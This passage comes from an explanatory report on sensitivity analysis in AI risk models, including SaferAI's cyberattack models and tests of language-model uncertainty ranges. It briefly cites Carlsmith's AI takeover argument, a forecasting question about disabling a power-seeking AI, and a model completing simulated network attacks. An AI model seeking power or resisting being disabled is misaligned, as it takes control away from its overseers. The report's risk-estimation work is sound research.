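Widening ranges and modelling shared errors takes experts' time, so an analyst has to choose which inputs to work on. They could reasonably choose the input that contributes most to the risk, because changing it would make people safer, or the one that contributes most to the uncertainty, because better evidence about it would improve the estimate. These are often different inputs. Suppose no attack can succeed without a step that everyone agrees works about 95% of the time. Blocking that step would remove the whole risk, but studying its success rate would hardly change the estimate.

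### Importance to the level of risk

Nuclear engineers measure a step's contribution to the level of risk by calculating what would happen if the step became certain or impossible. The small attack described earlier can serve as an example. The attacker gets into a network through a phishing email (30%) or a software flaw (20%), then has to run malicious code (50%), and the whole attack succeeds 22% of the time. Engineers have four main measures:

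- **Birnbaum importance** is the risk if the step always succeeds, minus the risk if it never does.
- **Risk achievement worth** is the risk if the step always succeeds, divided by the current risk.
- **Risk reduction worth** is the current risk, divided by the risk if the step never succeeds.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the chance that the attack succeeds by a route that includes the step, divided by the current risk.

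| Step | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.40 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 68% |
| Software flaw | 0.35 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Running malicious code | 0.44 | 2.0 | infinite | 100% |

The Fussell-Vesely figures for the two ways in add up to more than 100% because both sometimes work in the same attack.

Running malicious code ranks first on three measures but last on risk achievement worth. It already works half the time, so making it certain would only double the risk. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US nuclear regulator by Vesely, Davis and colleagues, recommends risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for identifying the features most important to keeping risk at its present level. A company looking for an improvement should therefore make malicious code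 harder to run, though its risk would rise most if its defences against phishing or software flaws failed completely.

The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* lists Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth as the measures in common use. Engineers use them to sort a plant's equipment into categories when they can't easily calculate how a safety requirement would change the accident rate.

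None of the four measures uses the experts' ranges, so ranges that are too narrow don't change them as long as the average probabilities are right. An error in those averages can change how the inputs rank, though. If phishing really worked only 10% of the time, its Fussell-Vesely importance would fall to 36% and the software flaw's would rise to 71%.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) describes structural importance, which engineers use when they don't know the probabilities. One version counts how often a step decides the outcome across all combinations of the other steps. Running malicious code decides the outcome in three of four combinations, and each way into the network does so in one of four. Bad estimates can't distort this measure, but it ignores whether a step is common or one in a million.

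### Dividing a change in risk with Shapley values

AI may change several inputs at once, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributed, because the answer depends on the order in which an analyst changes them. Suppose AI doubles the number of actors and triples their success rate, so expected damage rises from $10m to $60m. If the analyst changes the number of actors first, the extra actors add $10m and the higher success rate adds $40m. If the analyst changes the success rate first, it adds $20m and the extra actors add $30m.

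Shapley values remove this dependence on order by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. Here the average contributions are $20m for the actors and $30m for the success rate. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Szajowski and Średnicka describe how reliability researchers have adopted it.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues divide the change in the logarithm of risk instead. When risk is a product, the order then makes no difference, and each input's share is

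ln(new mean ÷ old mean) ÷ (the sum of these logarithms for all inputs).

The actors' share is ln(2)/ln(6), or 39%, and the success rate's share is 61%. If some inputs fall, Barrett and colleagues divide each input's logarithm by the sum of the logarithms' absolute values, so an input that lowers the risk has a negative share.

These shares explain a change in the level of risk by comparing two averages, without accounting for how uncertain either one is. Overprecision can still affect them, because the mean of a skewed distribution depends on its width. Suppose an expert gives a lognormal input the same median with and without AI. Her range runs from a third of the median to three times the median without AI, but only from 0.64 to 1.57 times the median with AI. The mean then falls by 17%, and AI appears to reduce the risk, although she may just have been less careful about the second range.

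### Contribution to uncertainty

One-at-a-time analysis is the simplest way to find which input contributes most to the uncertainty. The analyst moves each input from the bottom of its range to the top while holding the others at their medians, then plots the results as bars with the longest at the top. The chart is called a tornado diagram because of its shape. In the invented example, all four bars run from $3.3m to $30m. The chart is easy to read, but it leaves out cases where several inputs are high at once, so no bar comes near $1bn.

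**Sobol indices** divide the variance of the result among the inputs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, define two of them for a result Y and an input X:

- first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)
- total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index of an input X is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X. It is larger than the first-order index when X interacts with other inputs.

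In the invented example, the logarithm of the damage is the sum of the logarithms of the inputs, so on a log scale every input has a first-order and a total Sobol index of 25%. In dollars, each first-order index is 11% and each total index is 43%. The four first-order indices add up to only 45% because most of the variance in dollars comes from several inputs being high together. Analysts who report Sobol indices should therefore state which scale they used.

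**Borgonovo's delta** compares whole distributions instead of variances. The analyst draws the probability density curve for damage, then the curve for damage once one input is known, and takes half the area between them. Delta is the average of this half-area over all the values the input might take. It ranges from 0, for an input that has no effect, to 1, and it is the same whether damage is measured in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars. Each input in the invented example has a delta of about 0.18.

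Both methods describe the whole distribution of damage, but a catastrophe model is used mainly to study the tail. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes two ways to focus on a threshold. Target analysis ranks inputs by their influence on whether the result crosses the threshold. Conditional analysis ranks them by their influence on the result when it is already beyond the threshold.

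One form of target analysis calculates Sobol indices for a yes-or-no result, such as whether damage exceeds $1bn. In the invented example, each input has a first-order index of 0.4% but a total index of 84%. Knowing one input's value hardly helps to predict whether damage will exceed $1bn, because several inputs have to be high together. An analyst who looked only at the first-order indices would conclude that no input mattered.

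In the simulated cases where damage exceeds $1bn, each input is typically about 3.4 times its median, just above the top of the expert's range. The estimated chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on values above that range, where experts' judgments are least accurate.

**Shapley effects** apply the Shapley method to variance, so they measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result, not to the level of risk. They work even when inputs are correlated, while the usual Sobol indices assume independence. Analysts can also calculate them for whether the result crosses a threshold, but *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) finds that estimates from ordinary random sampling become unreliable when the event is rare, unless the sample is very large.

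### How an overprecise input escapes notice

All these measures of uncertainty assume that the experts' ranges are well calibrated. Suppose three of the experts in the invented example are well calibrated, but the damage expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. That expert's input appears to contribute 25% of the variance of log damage, the same as each of the others. With a range of the correct width, it would contribute 66% and the others 11% each. The chance of exceeding $1bn would rise from 0.028% to 1.1%.

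An input can also look negligible because its range is too narrow. Suppose the damage expert had given a range of $6.4m to $15.7m, when a calibrated range would have been $3.3m to $30m. Damage would then appear to contribute 5% of the variance and the other three inputs 32% each, although all four are really equally uncertain.

Analysts use the ranking to decide what to study. Murray and colleagues suggest focusing effort on the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper bound of the risk. This is good advice if the ranges are equally well calibrated. Otherwise, inputs from experts who admit to being unsure attract further study, while an overprecise expert's input attracts none, so nobody collects the evidence that would reveal her mistake.

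If every expert is overprecise to the same degree, the ranking of the inputs doesn't change. Widening all four ranges by the same factor leaves each input at 25% of the log variance, even though the chance of exceeding $1bn rises 280-fold at a 50% hit rate. But Lin and Bier found that overprecision differed greatly between experts and between questions, so an analyst shouldn't assume it is equal.

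*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), a review, notes that changing the inputs' assumed distributions can change their ranking by Sobol index. To test for this, Hart and Gremaud search for the small change to the distributions that would alter an index most, and estimate its effect by reweighting simulations they have already run. The test takes almost no computing time, but it assumes that every input lies between fixed limits. If an expert's limits are too tight, reweighting can't show what would happen outside them.

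### Widening each range in turn

A more direct remedy is to widen each input's range in turn, keeping the others at their original ranges, and report which change moves the tail most.

Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, give this idea a formal version for engineering models. They shift the mean or the variance of one input, then compare the new failure probability P′ with the original P:

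- index = P′/P − 1, if the probability rises
- index = 1 − P/P′, if it falls

A positive index means that the risk could be higher than estimated because the input's distribution is uncertain, so the input needs closer study. If the index is negative, the original estimate was cautious for that input. In the invented example, widening the original damage range to correct for a 50% hit rate gives an index of about 36.

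*Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (2017) extends the method to percentiles of the result. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) finds which changes of a given size to one input's distribution raise or lower a percentile most.

Lemaître and colleagues also reweight existing simulations to save computing time. This works only for modest changes to an input's distribution. For a bell curve, the reweighted estimate has infinite variance once the input's variance doubles, and correcting for a 50% hit rate multiplies the input's variance by about six. AI risk models usually take little computing time, so it is better to run the simulations again.

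The analyst also has to decide how far to widen each range. The table returns to the case where the damage expert gave the very narrow range of $6.4m to $15.7m. The analyst stretches one range at a time. In the middle column, the analyst uses the factor of 2.44 that corrects for a 50% hit rate. In the last column, the stretched range runs from a fifteenth of the median to fifteen times the median.

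| Range widened | Chance above $1bn, same factor | Chance above $1bn, same final width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0054% | 0.0054% |
| Damage per success | 0.028% | 1.1% |
| Any one of the others | 0.78% | 0.78% |

Multiplying each input's spread by the same factor leaves damage at the bottom of the ranking, because its spread was small to begin with. In a product of independent lognormal inputs, this test always reproduces the original ranking, so it can't reveal an important input that the ranking missed. It does show how much the tail of the result depends on each input's range.

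Damage ranks first when every input has the same final width. This shows that the low estimate relies on the damage expert's narrow range, so the analyst should ask her what evidence supports it. It doesn't prove that she is overprecise, because she may have excellent data. It seems best to report both tests, and to use a larger widening factor for any expert whose past ranges have missed more often.

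### Quantities, and probabilities near 1

The numbers of actors and attempts and the amount of damage have no natural upper limit, so an estimate of any of them could be ten or a hundred times too low. But a probability of 90% can rise only to 100%, which would increase the risk by a ninth. In the invented example, a chance of success ranging from 80% to 97% would contribute less than 0.5% of the variance of log damage if the other three ranges stayed the same.

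This ceiling limits the error from one of Barrett and colleagues' shortcuts. To save their experts' time, they did not ask about probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI. An error in a single 85% estimate can make the true risk at most 1.18 times the model's result. Such errors can multiply, though, so eight steps at 85% could together make the true risk up to 3.7 times the model's result.

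In a study of ransomware attacks on small businesses, Barrett and colleagues found that nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. They point out that this difference could arise simply because probabilities can't exceed 1, so it isn't evidence that the experts knew more about the probabilities.

A small probability can dominate the uncertainty instead, because its true value could be many times higher. In the invented example, the 0.001 chance of success could be up to a thousand times too low. If the expert's range ran from a twentieth of her median to twenty times her median, this input alone would contribute 71% of the log variance.

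A small uncertainty in a probability near 1 can also mean a large uncertainty in the risk. Suppose a company's defences stop 99% of attacks, with a range from 97% to 99.7%. The risk depends on the share of attacks that get through, which could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, a tenfold range. When ranking inputs, an analyst should therefore use the probability that multiplies the harm, which here is the chance that the defences fail.

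### What AI risk models have found

In 2023, a group of modellers turned Carlsmith's six-step argument into an interactive model in the program Analytica. Users could enter their own probabilities or choose those of experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's work for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' answers implied a median risk of 9.15%, but varied greatly from one reviewer to another.

The modellers also tested how uncertainty about the six probabilities affects the result. They started from Carlsmith's figures and gradually increased the spread around all six. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved, as expected when errors are independent. Because they increased all six spreads together, the test could not show which step mattered most.

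The reviewers disagreed widely about whether the relevant AI systems would be feasible in time, with probabilities spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. Nearly all of them gave a probability close to 1 that a complete takeover would be an existential catastrophe, so this last step contributes little to the disagreement. In the contest entrant's survey, described earlier, containment was the main source of disagreement instead. Both results measure differences between people's best guesses, so neither can show whether any one person's uncertainty range was too narrow.

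McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for future events that would change people's minds about AI risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and about earlier events that would raise or lower that probability. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast of extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

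McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much someone expects an answer to change her forecast. The simplest version is the average size of the change. If an event has probability *p*, and her forecast of extinction would differ by *d* percentage points depending on whether it happens,

average change = 2 × p × (1 − p) × d.

If a forecaster's forecast would differ by 5 points depending on whether an event with a 10% chance happens, learning the outcome would change her forecast by 0.9 points on average. For an event with a 0.1% chance and a difference of 49 points, the average change would be only 0.1 points.

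The table shows the five most informative questions from the interviews and, in the last row, the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Each score is the average share of their uncertainty about extinction that forecasters expect the answer to resolve.

| Question | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
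| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or services | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI (popular question) | 0.28% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The superforecasters most valued questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had aligned AI.

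The study suggests that careful interviews produce better questions, but its ranking of questions is fragile because it depends on eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. Even the best question would resolve only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty.

Overconfidence can hide an important question just as it can hide an important input. If the forecaster in the example wrongly gave the first event a 1% chance instead of 10%, its value would drop from 0.9 points to 0.1. The eight forecasters' ranking might therefore have missed the events that would surprise them most.

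More recent models of AI-aided cyberattack use Shapley values to explain changes in risk and Borgonovo's delta to explain uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling saw sensitivity analysis and stable Shapley rankings as promising checks on a model's quality. If the result hardly changes when an input varies a lot, they argue, errors in that input may matter less. This is right if the analyst varies the input well beyond the expert's range, but within an overprecise range the result will hardly change even if the input is very important. Similarly, a ranking could stay the same across several groups of experts because they are all overprecise about the same input.

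### Inputs that the model leaves out

No measure can rank an input that the model doesn't contain. The shares of log variance for the four inputs in the invented example add up to 100% however much the model leaves out. Suppose the inputs' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they all depend on how capable AI becomes. Capability then accounts for 80% of the variance, and the independent error in each input accounts for 5%. But if capability isn't in the model, Shapley effects assign 25% to each of the four inputs, and an analyst could spend months refining them one at a time without studying the main source of uncertainty.

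A model's structure can matter as much as its inputs. In one later model based on Carlsmith's argument, accounting for the passage of time reduced the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. Ranking the original six probabilities by influence could not have revealed this effect, because time was not among them.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but the same result for which of three safety measures would help most, which can be enough to choose one. If they give different results for the best measure, the analyst can look for the assumption responsible. Agreement between the results is weaker evidence when the same experts supplied the ranges for both models, because an input whose range an expert made too narrow will look unimportant in both.

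## What narrow ranges did in nine models of AI-aided cyberattack

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine risk models of AI-aided cyberattack. They are probably the best documented case of narrow ranges changing a result in AI risk modelling. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray and colleagues used human experts for one model and a language model for the other eight. In two of those eight, the best AI then available appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues think the language model's narrow ranges were partly responsible.

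### How SaferAI built the models

The attackers in the nine scenarios range from an amateur, who diverts a small company's payments, to a leading state's espionage unit. Every model has the same four main inputs as the invented example: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

SaferAI estimated these inputs for three levels of AI. At the first level, the baseline, attackers get no real help from AI. SaferAI's researchers took the baseline estimates from incident reports and published statistics, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The second level is the best AI available in October 2025, and the third is a hypothetical AI that can do every task in the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. To connect benchmark tasks to inputs, SaferAI asked experts to estimate an input for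 attackers whose AI could reliably do a given task but nothing harder.

Each expert had to give 50 best guesses (five tasks for each of ten inputs), with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. Nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached agreed to take part. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a SaferAI post on LessWrong, reports that one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. The human experts therefore estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business.

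For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. It also answered the questions about the ransomware scenario, so that SaferAI could compare its answers with those of the human experts. A human expert then checked all its estimates for implausible values. The simulations drew from one expert's estimates at a time, whether that expert was human or played by the model.

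### Nine experts who disagreed

Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Murray and colleagues could not check how often the experts' ranges contained them. Instead, they tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each answer, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between her best guess and the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 if her answers fall in the same order when ranked by either measure and about 0 if the measures are unrelated. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

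Murray and colleagues suggest that some experts adjust their ranges appropriately, while others may be consistently over- or underconfident. But a high score does not show that an expert's ranges are wide enough, because she could halve the width of every range without changing their order or her score. Units could also raise the scores unless the researchers rescaled the answers first, because ranges and disagreements are both large for damage in dollars and both small for probabilities. A low score is more worrying, since it means that an expert was about as sure of herself when she was far from her colleagues as when she agreed with them. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could be far from the truth.

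The experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. An expert's range covers her doubt about the quantity but not the chance that she misread the question.

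Disagreement can widen the combined distribution even if every expert's own range is too narrow. When a simulation draws from one expert at a time,

variance of the combined result = average variance within each expert's results + variance between the experts' means.

Suppose eight experts' answers each imply damage of $10m a year, the ninth's imply $1bn, and none expresses any uncertainty. The mean is then $120m, although every result in the middle half of the simulated distribution is $10m. In the human estimates of total risk, the mean was also above the middle half of the distribution, so part of their heavy tail may have come from disagreement between experts rather than from wide ranges.

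### How the simulated experts differed

Five characters played by one language model offer less of this protection. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts varied less than the human experts, and suspect the characters were too similar. The simulated experts were also less consistent than the humans in giving wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's.

The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies three quantities together. If the simulated experts' average for each quantity were 54% lower than the humans', total risk would be a tenth as high. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of how much AI increased risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.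 Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the totals for the other scenarios may be too low.

The language model's risk estimates were also inconsistent. SaferAI had told the language model that an AI able to do a hard task could do all the easier ones too, so the estimates should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but sometimes they did. This may be because the estimates depended on each task's relevance to the attack as well as its difficulty. The humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

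To compare the tails without differences in scale, Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from each distribution of total risk and divided by the width of its middle half. The tails based on human estimates grew heavier as AI became more capable, while those based on the language model's estimates showed no such pattern. The human result makes sense because nobody had seen the most capable AI in the study.

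In nearly all nine models, the variance of total risk rose with AI capability, which Murray and colleagues interpret as an increase in tail risk. But variance in dollars rises whenever damage does. If every possible amount of damage triples, the variance is nine times as large, even though relative uncertainty is unchanged. The comparison of tail shapes is better evidence, although it covers only the ransomware scenario.

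The estimates for very capable AI soon became more important. The best system in SaferAI's study completed 55% of the Cybench tasks, but by the end of 2025 the best score was 82%. Forecasters failed to predict this, partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend, according to Epoch AI. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has since reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed both of its simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other.

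### How AI appeared to reduce risk

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model had received the baseline ranges for these scenarios, but it often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a much narrower, more symmetric one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that SaferAI's researchers think the most likely damage from a successful attack without AI is $10m, and they fit a PERT distribution that runs from $1m to $100m. Its mean is $23.5m, more than twice the best guess, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it.

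The language model then estimates the damage when attackers use AI. It raises its best guess by half, to $15m, on the judgment that AI helps them, but its distribution runs only from $7.5m to $22.5m. That distribution is symmetric, so its mean is also $15m, and expected damage falls by 36% even though the best guess rose.

| Estimate | Best guess | Distribution runs from | Mean | Change in mean |
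|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | $10m | $1m to $100m | $23.5m | |
| AI helps, same relative width | $15m | $1.5m to $150m | $35.3m | +50% |
| AI helps, narrow range | $15m | $7.5m to $22.5m | $15m | −36% |
| AI makes no difference, narrow range | $10m | $5m to $15m | $10m | −57% |
| AI hinders, same relative width | $9m | $0.9m to $90m | $21.2m | −10% |
| AI hinders, narrow range | $9m | $4.5m to $13.5m | $9m | −62% |

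Smaller decreases compound when they affect several inputs. If the mean of each of the four inputs fell by 20%, total expected damage would fall by 59%. All four means fell in the espionage scenario.

Murray and colleagues also offer a second explanation, which they call operational friction. The language model often wrote that the AI of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This could be true, though the language model also wrote that a leading state's hackers could probably avoid most of the trouble. However, the language model's reasons are weak evidence for friction, because SaferAI seems to have suggested the idea. In the prompt for probabilities published in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues told the language model to account for friction and said that AI errors made failure more likely.

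Friction, where AI hinders attackers, should lower the best guess, whereas narrowing a lopsided range lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same or rises. SaferAI could separate the two effects by keeping the language model's best guesses, giving each a range with the baseline's relative width, and rerunning the simulation. Any remaining fall would come from the best guesses, and in the last row of the table it would be 10% instead of 62%. Murray and colleagues say that the two causes worked together, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

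It is hard to defend the narrower ranges as real knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how many attackers there are without AI can hardly know more precisely how many there would be with it. If *B* is the baseline value and *M* is the factor by which AI multiplies it, and the errors in the two are independent, then

variance of ln(value with AI) = variance of ln(*B*) + variance of ln(*M*).

The range with AI should therefore be at least as wide, in ratio terms, as the range without it, unless AI pushes the input towards a natural limit, as when a probability nears 100%. Asking the experts directly for the multiplier would have avoided the problem, because the baseline's width would cancel out of the comparison.

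Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but think relative results, such as which risks deserve priority, can be useful. Relative results are often safer because an error that affects both sides of a comparison tends to cancel out. The error doesn't cancel out here because SaferAI's researchers produced the baseline ranges and the language model produced the ranges with AI. If both sets of ranges had been equally narrow in the example, the mean would have risen from $10m to $15m, and the risk model would have correctly shown a 50% increase.

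Comparing medians instead of means would not have helped much either. SaferAI treats the best guess as the most likely value, so the median of a lopsided distribution also moves when the range narrows. In the row where AI makes no difference, the median falls from about $20m to $10m.

The same error can make AI look more dangerous when a range extends further below the best guess than above it. One baseline probability in the methodology paper has a best guess of 70% and a range from 25% to 90%. A beta distribution fitted to those figures has a mean of about 62%. If the language model kept the best guess but narrowed the range to 60–80%, the mean would rise to about 69%, and AI would appear to make success 12% more likely. SaferAI therefore cannot correct its results by raising them all.

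### What the rankings are worth

SaferAI's Shapley values depend on each input's mean with and without AI, so narrow ranges can even change the sign of an input's share. Suppose, as in the example, that AI doubles the number of actors and raises damage per success by half. The correct shares are 63% for actors and 37% for damage. With the language model's narrow range for damage, they become 61% and −39%, which makes it look as if the change in damage reduced the risk.

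Murray and colleagues found negative shares in four of the nine scenarios, and again attribute them to friction and narrow ranges. They also report that none of the four inputs was the main cause of increased risk in every scenario, and that the number of attempts per actor was not the main cause in any. The reasons the language model generated for the latter result included attackers' limited infrastructure and a higher risk of being caught. These reasons may be sound, but the ranking is weak evidence for them until someone repeats it with ranges of matching width.

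SaferAI used Borgonovo's delta to measure how much each input contributed to the uncertainty, and all four seemed to contribute about equally. They may really do so, but the scores would also come out equal if a language model gave every input a range of similar relative width. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about the other inputs, which suggests that the contributions are unequal. Without better evidence on the ranges, the equal scores are a poor reason to spread research effort evenly.

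Results for the ransomware scenario do not depend on the language model. SaferAI reports in its LessWrong post that the human experts' estimates of risk rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench uses real software flaws, so it may be a better guide to real attacks, but its tasks are also harder. The experts' estimates also implied that the AI of late 2025 raised the chance of success mainly at one step of the attack, while more capable AI would help more evenly across the steps. The mismatch between human and simulated ranges does not affect these findings, though the humans' ranges may well have been too narrow as well.

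### What SaferAI's own tests checked

The inflated ransomware estimate described earlier was part of a test of SaferAI's review process. SaferAI altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model and rewrote the reasons to match. It warned the reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, that some values might be false. He objected to all three altered values and was right each time about whether the value was too high or too low. When SaferAI raised a best guess from 70% to 90%, he called it a little high, and when it cut another from 90% to 25%, he said the step would not be much of an obstacle to attackers.

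Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. Their test is some evidence that review catches large errors in the best guess, but it had only one reviewer, who knew to look for mistakes. The paper gives his comments only on the altered values, so a reader can't tell whether he also objected to many of the genuine ones. Every alteration moved the best guess by at least 20 percentage points. A test for overprecision would keep the best guess and halve the range, and it is very uncertain whether a reviewer would notice that change.

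The tests of the language model also covered only its best guesses, so it could have passed all of them with ranges that were much too narrow. SaferAI found that the model could judge how hard Cybench tasks were and generally gave higher estimates for more capable AI. It also responded sensibly when SaferAI changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences, and its answers were close to those of one of two groups of human experts. When SaferAI described the same AI systems by their Cybench results and then by their BountyBench results, the two sets of estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

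### A direct test of language models' ranges

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, did compare language models' ranges with known answers. They took the published results of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked a language model playing five experts to estimate it from the others. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's study, so the two projects are not fully independent.)

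For the two most advanced models Lorenz and Fritz tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the best guesses were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The best guesses were also well calibrated in one sense. When Lorenz and Fritz grouped predictions of similar size, the average prediction in each group was typically within a few points of the average result.

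The ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures, or saw them described as "calibrated", could easily assume the ranges were sound too.

Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. They asked for plausible ranges without specifying how likely each should be to contain the answer, so the hit rates do not strictly measure overprecision. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centered correctly, an analyst who used them as 90% ranges would have to widen them by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2, though people's 90% ranges are typically no better.

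The ranges in a catastrophe model may well be worse, because this test was easier. The language models saw the scores of similar AI systems, and every answer had to lie between 0% and 100%. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates on two of the three benchmarks no longer rose with the true scores. SaferAI's questions about future AI resemble that version, since a hypothetical system has no name or record to draw on. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the system being estimated had beaten all the others, so the language model had to extrapolate beyond the scores it had seen. Estimating the effects of an AI that can do every benchmark task requires the same kind of extrapolation.

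Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with their own simulated experts, who agreed with the human panel on most inputs but differed more on open-ended counts. They read the reasons behind one persistent gap and found that the question was ambiguous about what experts should assume. After they reworded it, the new estimates were consistent. Some of the disagreement that SaferAI found between humans and the language model may therefore come from different readings of a question. The way to correct that is to reword the question rather than move either side's best guess or widen its range.

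### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's LessWrong post, argued that experts would estimate the damage better if someone described the AI system to them and asked for the total directly. An expert who estimates the total can account for effects that SaferAI's multiplication leaves out. Fabien's examples were that criminals will launch many more attacks if attacks become very profitable, and that companies will spend more on defence if losses grow.

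SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier. They also pointed to a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the answers. They accepted that these studies might not apply to their models, and that the benefit might be lost when they combined the parts. They also wanted to know where the risk comes from, which they couldn't learn from a single total.

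The two sides disagreed most about how to interpret expert consensus. SaferAI considered it an advantage that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic answered that if experts agree about the parts but not the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the parts, and the model's results leave out that uncertainty. SaferAI's researchers thought that experts might instead be imagining different attacks when they estimate a total. Both could be right, but the critic's point is more serious for a safety decision, because an analyst can clear up a misunderstanding by rewording the question, while the results will still omit experts' doubts about the model's structure.

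Overprecision alone doesn't favour either decomposing a risk or estimating the total directly. If every input's range is too narrow by the same factor on a log scale, the range for their product is too narrow by that factor too. An equally overprecise expert who estimated the total directly would also give a range that was too narrow by that factor. The decomposed model does worse if it also treats shared errors as independent. SaferAI's researchers called independence a limiting assumption of their models. They considered using copulas to model correlations, but were unsure whether these would help if experts estimated the correlations badly.

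*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* took the direct approach and asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts could consider anything they thought relevant, but their answers don't show which step accounts for the fivefold increase, or what evidence would change it.

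SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and is trying a more qualitative approach for loss of control. It would like to ask experts to estimate the total as well as the separate parts, and use their totals to find where the detailed models are unrealistic, but has so far lacked the time and the money to pay them. If the same experts gave a much wider range for the total than the simulation produced from their separate answers, the model would probably be leaving out something they knew about.

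## Detecting ranges that are too narrow

SaferAI could not check its experts' ranges against the true values. An analyst in this position can still test the experts on related questions with known answers, or look for contradictions among their existing estimates.

### Cooke's accuracy score

The standard test uses seed questions. Cooke and two colleagues proposed it in 1988, as part of a procedure now known as the classical model. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each seed question, just as they do for the quantities the analyst wants to know. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the analyst turns the answers into a "statistical accuracy" score:

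1. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th.
2. The analyst counts the share of true answers in each bin, s₁ to s₄.
3. The analyst compares these with the shares p₁ to p₄ that a calibrated expert should have in the long run, which are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. For N questions, divergence = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). An empty bin adds nothing, and the divergence is zero if the shares match exactly.
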